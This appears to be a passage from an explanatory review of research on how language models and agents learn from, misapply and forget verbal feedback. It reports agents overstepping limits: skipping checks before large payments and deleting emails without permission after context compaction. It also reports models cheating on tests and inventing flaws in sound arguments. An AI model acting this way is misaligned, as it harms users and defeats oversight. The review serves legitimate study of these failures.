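A comment can also be right but too vague to help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in answers and generated user replies that supplied the correction, pointed to the problem, or said only that the answer was wrong. The feedback helped Gemini 3 Flash repair its answers, but the benefit shrank as the replies became vaguer. The theory of learning from language feedback predicts roughly this order.

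Models also often fail to make full use of clear and correct feedback, as *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports. The researchers ruled out several possible causes, including the model's confidence in its first answer and the complexity of the reasoning, but couldn't explain the resistance. Sampling the models' answers in different ways helped only a little. Making models more stubborn would protect them from bad criticism but could lead them to use even less of the good feedback, and making them more obedient would do the reverse.

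### Corrections applied too widely

A learner can accept a correct comment and still get its scope wrong. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that models given feedback like "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in their instructions also applied it where it wasn't relevant.

The paper's solution was to turn the sentence into examples of where it does and doesn't apply. If the user wants only code in reply to Python coding questions, a language model writes requests that the rule covers (such as one for a simple Python program), requests that only look similar (such as whether Python or another language is more popular), and requests unrelated to the feedback. The method then trains the model to change its answers to the first group and leave the others unchanged. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30% while the model followed the feedback about as well as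 before.

An unwanted change of style is only a nuisance, but the same mistake can be dangerous when an agent acts on its user's behalf. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

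The researchers then gave a fresh copy of the same model the note and a far more serious task, such as sending a large payment. In each task, asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Agents that had no note acted without checking in fewer than 1% of cases. With a note, the rate was 66% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the kind of task.

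Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. They turned a remark about one chore into a general statement that the user doesn't want to confirm actions, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. But even when given the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the two models applied the user's permission too broadly and acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

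The mushroom experiment suggests one remedy, which is to have the learner estimate the speaker's horizon. "You don't need to keep asking me" sounds like an instruction for the present task, so such a learner might not apply it to a payment. Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

Remarks about criticism had similar effects. Some users said that uncritical feedback had hurt them, for example by letting them fail an exam. With notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%.

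Notes about procedures could mislead too. With notes from legitimately updating some outdated software tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs on a benchmark where the tests contradict the specification, compared with 29% without notes. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%. That is encouraging, although Fable 5 invented flaws in more than half of the sound arguments after the remarks about criticism. The researchers tested mostly Claude models and designed the high-stakes tasks to expose this kind of failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

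FLEX also broadened what its user said, from "laptop" to "electronics", and this was usually an improvement. But FLEX broadened a prohibition, while the agents with notes broadened a permission. A robot that extends a prohibition too far takes some unnecessary detours, whereas one that extends a permission too far skips a check that might have prevented serious damage. So when the scope of a remark is unclear and a mistake would be hard to undo, it is safer to interpret prohibitions broadly and permissions narrowly. If the owner says "you needn't ask before clearing the table", the robot can throw away the paper cups, but it should still ask before it moves the borrowed laptop.

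## Whether the lesson lasts once the teacher stops speaking

An owner who tells a robot "never carry drinks over my laptop" on Monday doesn't expect to repeat it on Friday. If the robot runs on a language model, there are three ways to keep the instruction. It can stay in the model's context, the text the model processes each time it chooses an action. The robot can save it in a file and put it back into the context when it seems relevant. Or developers can use it to train the model. Only training makes the robot internalise the lesson, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text.

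### Prohibitions that fade in a long conversation

A sentence in the context takes effect immediately and is easy to withdraw, but its influence can weaken as more text follows it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, asked 12 language models to investigate a simulated fault in a web application and gave them eight rules for their replies. Three rules required something, such as the incident's reference number, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report.

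Mistral Large 3 included the reference number in every report, but the share of its reports without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. The rule against bullet points was still in the context, and nobody had withdrawn it. Gamage also tracked each rule separately for three other models. Two showed the same pattern, while the third, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout. Repeating the rules restored compliance.

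Failures increased with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns made little difference. The required items may have held up better because the model's earlier replies contain them and so serve as reminders, whereas a reply without bullet points doesn't show that they were forbidden. If the robot still announces each delivery as instructed, the owner may wrongly assume that it is also following the laptop rule.

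These were formatting rules, and a model would normally use bullet points in a long report. Gamage didn't test whether bans on revealing passwords or running unknown code fade at the same rate.

### What a summary leaves out

In longer tasks, the feedback may disappear altogether, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent approaches the limit, its software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

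Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction in that message, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions. The summaries may still have misled the agent, since at least one had redefined the task as deleting emails.

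The researchers then inserted limits and preferences into long records of conversations and agents' work. On average, only 17% survived compaction. That average includes two simple methods that don't ask a model for a summary and kept almost nothing. The researchers had also joined many unrelated conversations, so a model writing a summary could easily conclude that an early limit no longer applied.

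Real coding sessions gave a less alarming average, but summaries dropped prohibitions much more often than instructions about what to build. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that a language model had identified in 44 sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what the agent should leave alone or not do. If every summary lost prohibitions at that rate, about a quarter would remain after three summaries.

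Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and that it doesn't need a prohibition to do so. An agent can also work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a request to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

In another experiment, agents had to rebuild programs without copying the originals or using the internet. The first summary left out about one of the task's three rules on average, and the tenth about two, even though the request explicitly asked for constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

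Software can avoid this loss by keeping limits separate from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a program that extracts the user's constraints and appends them to the compacted context. More than 90% of the constraints were then preserved, and models chose the action that respected the constraint in 93% to 96% of test questions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends a permanent record of an agent's permissions, prohibitions and stopping conditions. Its tests suggest that shortening the context is safe as long as these limits stay in it.

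A permanent record works well for a few limits that always apply. But if an owner has made hundreds of corrections, the robot may have to retrieve the relevant ones for each delivery, and a search for "laptop" could miss a note about "my work machine". The wording of the notes also matters. Liang and colleagues found that agents turned remarks about one chore into general permissions.

### Training on revised answers

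When developers use a comment to train the model, nobody has to keep or retrieve it afterward, but the developers must first turn it into something the model can learn from. For example, "You added up every number instead of every other one" describes a mistake but doesn't show the model a correct program.

An early solution was imitation learning from language feedback. Scheurer and colleagues tried it on text summaries in 2022, and Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, developed it further and extended it to code. It has five steps:

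1. The model attempts a task.
2. A person comments on what is wrong with the attempt.
3. A model revises the attempt with the comment in its context.
4. A test or another model selects the revisions that are good enough.
5. The developers train the original model to produce the selected revision from the task alone.

The last step removes the need for the comment. The coffee robot would learn to take the detour when told "bring me a coffee", with no mention of the laptop.

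Chen and colleagues tested the method on short Python tasks with CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, a small model even at the time. After training on 78 revised programs, 36% of the model's programs passed all the tests, up from 26% before training. Training on the tasks' own reference programs gave only 22%, and training on repairs written by people gave 33%. The researchers think the revisions were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model would have written itself. This suggests that correcting a learner's own attempt works better than showing it someone else's correct one, although 78 programs is a small sample.

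The comments had to be good. When InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote both the comments and the revisions, the trained model passed only 19% or 25% of the time, depending on InstructGPT's prompt.

The researchers trained GPT-3 on 5,000 revised summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for a version trained on human-written summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also had a reward model, trained on people's preferences, choose the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions. This raised the rate to 50.8%, about level with the human summaries. Comments and preferences therefore seem to have contributed different information.

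In this method, the model trains on the correction but never on the critique that led to it. Tayal and colleagues describe later methods that keep the critique in the training input, so the model learns how critiques lead to corrections. This preserves more information, but the model may also learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

### Learning to answer without the critique

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, by Song, Chen and colleagues, combines critiques with scores, aiming to train a model that gives good first answers when no critic is available. Rewarding the model for both its first answer and its revision often doesn't achieve this, because the model can earn more reward just by getting better at using the critique. A robot trained that way might still pass over the laptop on every first attempt and respond well only after someone complains.

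The paper's first method is self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and here the model imitates itself as it behaves after a critique:

1. The model gives several answers to the same question, and each receives a score.
2. A critic comments on the answers.
3. The model revises each answer with the critique in its context, and each revision receives a score.
4. Training makes each revision more or less likely as a first answer to the original question, with no critique in the context.

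The direction and size of the change in the last step depend on

A = R − b

where R is the score of the revision and b is a baseline. A positive A makes the revision more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely.

The standard baseline would be the average score of the revisions, but it fails when the critiques work well. Suppose the model revises 8 answers, a correct revision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each revision has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 8 are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%. In that case the average is 1, so the advantage A is 0 for every revision. About two times in three, then, the model learns nothing from the critiques, even though its first answers may have been mostly wrong.

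Song and colleagues therefore use the average score of the first answers as b. If 2 of the 8 were right, b is 0.25, so each correct revision gets an A of 0.75. When all the revisions are right, the update is zero only if all the first answers were right too, in which case there is nothing left to learn from that question.

The method accepts some bias in return for stability. The revisions come from a model that has seen the critique, so an exact calculation would weight each one by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. These weights vary enormously for long answers. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the critique, the weight for the whole answer is about 0.007. In the experiments, leaving the weights out worked better.

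In the second method, feedback modelling, the model is also trained to predict the critic's actual words from the question and its own answer. The coffee robot would learn to predict "you went over the laptop" after taking that route. This gives the model something to learn from every failure, even when success is too rare for it to learn much from scores, though it isn't obvious that predicting complaints should improve behaviour.

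The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows scores for the learner's first answers after training, with no critique available. Scores run from 0 to 1 for puzzles and maths, and from 1 to 10 for writing. The names in brackets are training sets.

| Task | Untrained | Score only | Score for both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
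|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
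| LitBench (writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat score-based training in every row. The gains were largest on two of the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and much smaller in maths. The claim that rewarding both answers does little for the first does not hold for Binary Matrix, where that approach reached 0.950.

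The researchers also replaced each critique with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so both the content of the critiques and the chance to try again mattered. The HELiX experiments did not include this comparison.

A critique can teach more than the correct solution. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that a model trained with step-by-step critiques of its reasoning scored 16.11 points higher than one trained on right-or-wrong scores, and 5.27 points higher than one whose teacher saw the reference solution. In the theory of information in feedback, a full solution leaves the least to discover, but a critique of the model's own attempt changes only the steps that went wrong.

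Self-distillation doesn't always make full use of the feedback. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports that self-distillation gives agents only modest gains, and recommends that they also learn to predict the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the teacher alongside the student, so that the teacher gets better at turning critiques into good answers.

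Another option is to train a separate model to stand in for the teacher. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues) used a large language model to judge which of an agent's actions were helping with its task. A small model learned to predict these judgements and then chose actions for the agent to imitate, including in environments where the large model had given no feedback.

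### Praise and directions in users' replies

In experiments, critics comment on every answer, but most users just reply. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on these replies while people use it, looking for two kinds of information in each reply.

The first is evaluative. A judge model rates the agent's last action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority rating becomes the score. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" earns a +1, and a repeated request implies a −1.

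The second is directive. The judge decides whether the reply contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", and if so writes a short hint. The system adds the hint to the model's context and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer, along with some alternatives. Training then moves the model towards these probabilities when the hint is absent. A reply without a correction affects only the score.

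To test this, the researchers used a language model to play three users with different preferences. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The first message in each session didn't mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first response satisfied the user three sessions in a row. They also tested two systems, Mem0 and Cognee, that store what they learn and leave the model unchanged.

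| Method | Sessions, three users sharing a model | Sessions, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was the slowest, probably because many replies don't contain any. Adding hints to scores saved about four to six sessions. But for a single user, training was no faster than storing notes, so its main advantage there is that it doesn't take up space in the context.

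The student's preference comes closest to a prohibition, since it ruled out formatting such as bold text and numbered lists. It took 19.2 sessions to train in with a separate model and 13.4 with Mem0. Either would be far too many sessions for teaching a rule about drinks and laptops.

When choosing between hints, the system also favours those that keep the model's likely words likely. This makes training more stable, and with a larger model, choosing hints at random took about four sessions longer. It could be a drawback for unusual limits, though, because the system may pass over a hint that requires a big change in favour of one that requires a smaller change.

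Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the reply itself, with no judge to write a hint or assign a score. For each token yᵢ of the model's original answer y to a conversation x, they calculate

Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ given x, the user's reply and the earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ given x and the earlier tokens) ]

In their example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from, say, 60% to 6%, the comma's A is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. Training can leave "YES" itself unchanged. For the coffee robot, the same calculation could discourage the turn towards the laptop without changing the rest of the route.

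The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on one test of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on one of following instructions. The gains are small but required no ratings or specially written critiques. However, the method has no separate score for whether a user's complaint was justified. Song and colleagues score each revision, so their model needn't learn from a critique that makes an answer worse.

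### Whether later training undoes the lesson

These training experiments measure skill at puzzles, maths, code and writing, or adaptation to a user's style. It is unclear how well even these lessons last through further training.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained this way on coding problems balanced learning the new task and keeping its other abilities better than one trained on scores. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had a model learn from itself with demonstrations rather than critiques in its context. The model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

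Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Denser ≠ Better*, when they trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. Self-distillation with feedback first raised its maths score from 32.7% to 56.4%, but the score fell back to 34.4% after the other three subjects. A version whose teacher changed quickly during training collapsed after the third subject. Training on scores raised the maths score only to 44.7% at first, but the model finished above its starting level in every category tested.

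These results don't directly contradict each other, since the coding study added only one new task and Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations. But they show that a signal for every word can be a drawback as well as an advantage, because it changes the model faster but also teaches it any quirks in the teacher's wording.

A limit may be harder to preserve than a skill, because later training can reward the model for breaking it. Training a robot to make tea doesn't reward it for forgetting how to do sums, but training it for speed does reward it for crossing the laptop, which saves 3 seconds each time. Stephan and colleagues showed that developers can train a model on a verbal prohibition like the one about emojis, but they focused on its scope. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have taught a model a prohibition through verbal feedback, trained it further for another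 purpose, and then checked whether the prohibition still held.

In the closest test on a language model, Khursheed and colleagues used written constitutions to teach the model a rule against harm, then rewarded it for breaking the rule. The rule slowed the model's shift toward harmful behavior but didn't prevent it.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem mathematically, with an agent that learns from rewards instead of words. The agent chooses between completing its task and respecting a rule in proportion to how often people have rewarded it for each. Suppose people rewarded the robot for going round the laptop in 90 deliveries and for crossing it in 10, so that it now crosses 10% of the time. If later training rewards only crossing, the robot will cross half the time after 80 more deliveries. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would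 need 800.

However, the robot starts breaking the rule more often long before that. After the first 20 of those deliveries, 30 of the 120 rewards in its record are for crossing, so it crosses a quarter of the time. If the robot remembers only its last 100 deliveries, it will cross half the time after about 44 deliveries instead of 80, and after 100 it will have forgotten the rule completely. In experiments with small neural networks, Brennan and colleagues found that retaining past experience also mattered, though this doesn't show that large language models behave the same way.

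They treat a hard prohibition as the extreme case, a belief so strong that no later experience can change it. Such a ban would protect the laptop however long the robot trained for speed, but it would also make mistakes permanent. If someone mistook a chopping board for a laptop and banned the robot from crossing it, no amount of praise for the direct route would remove the ban.
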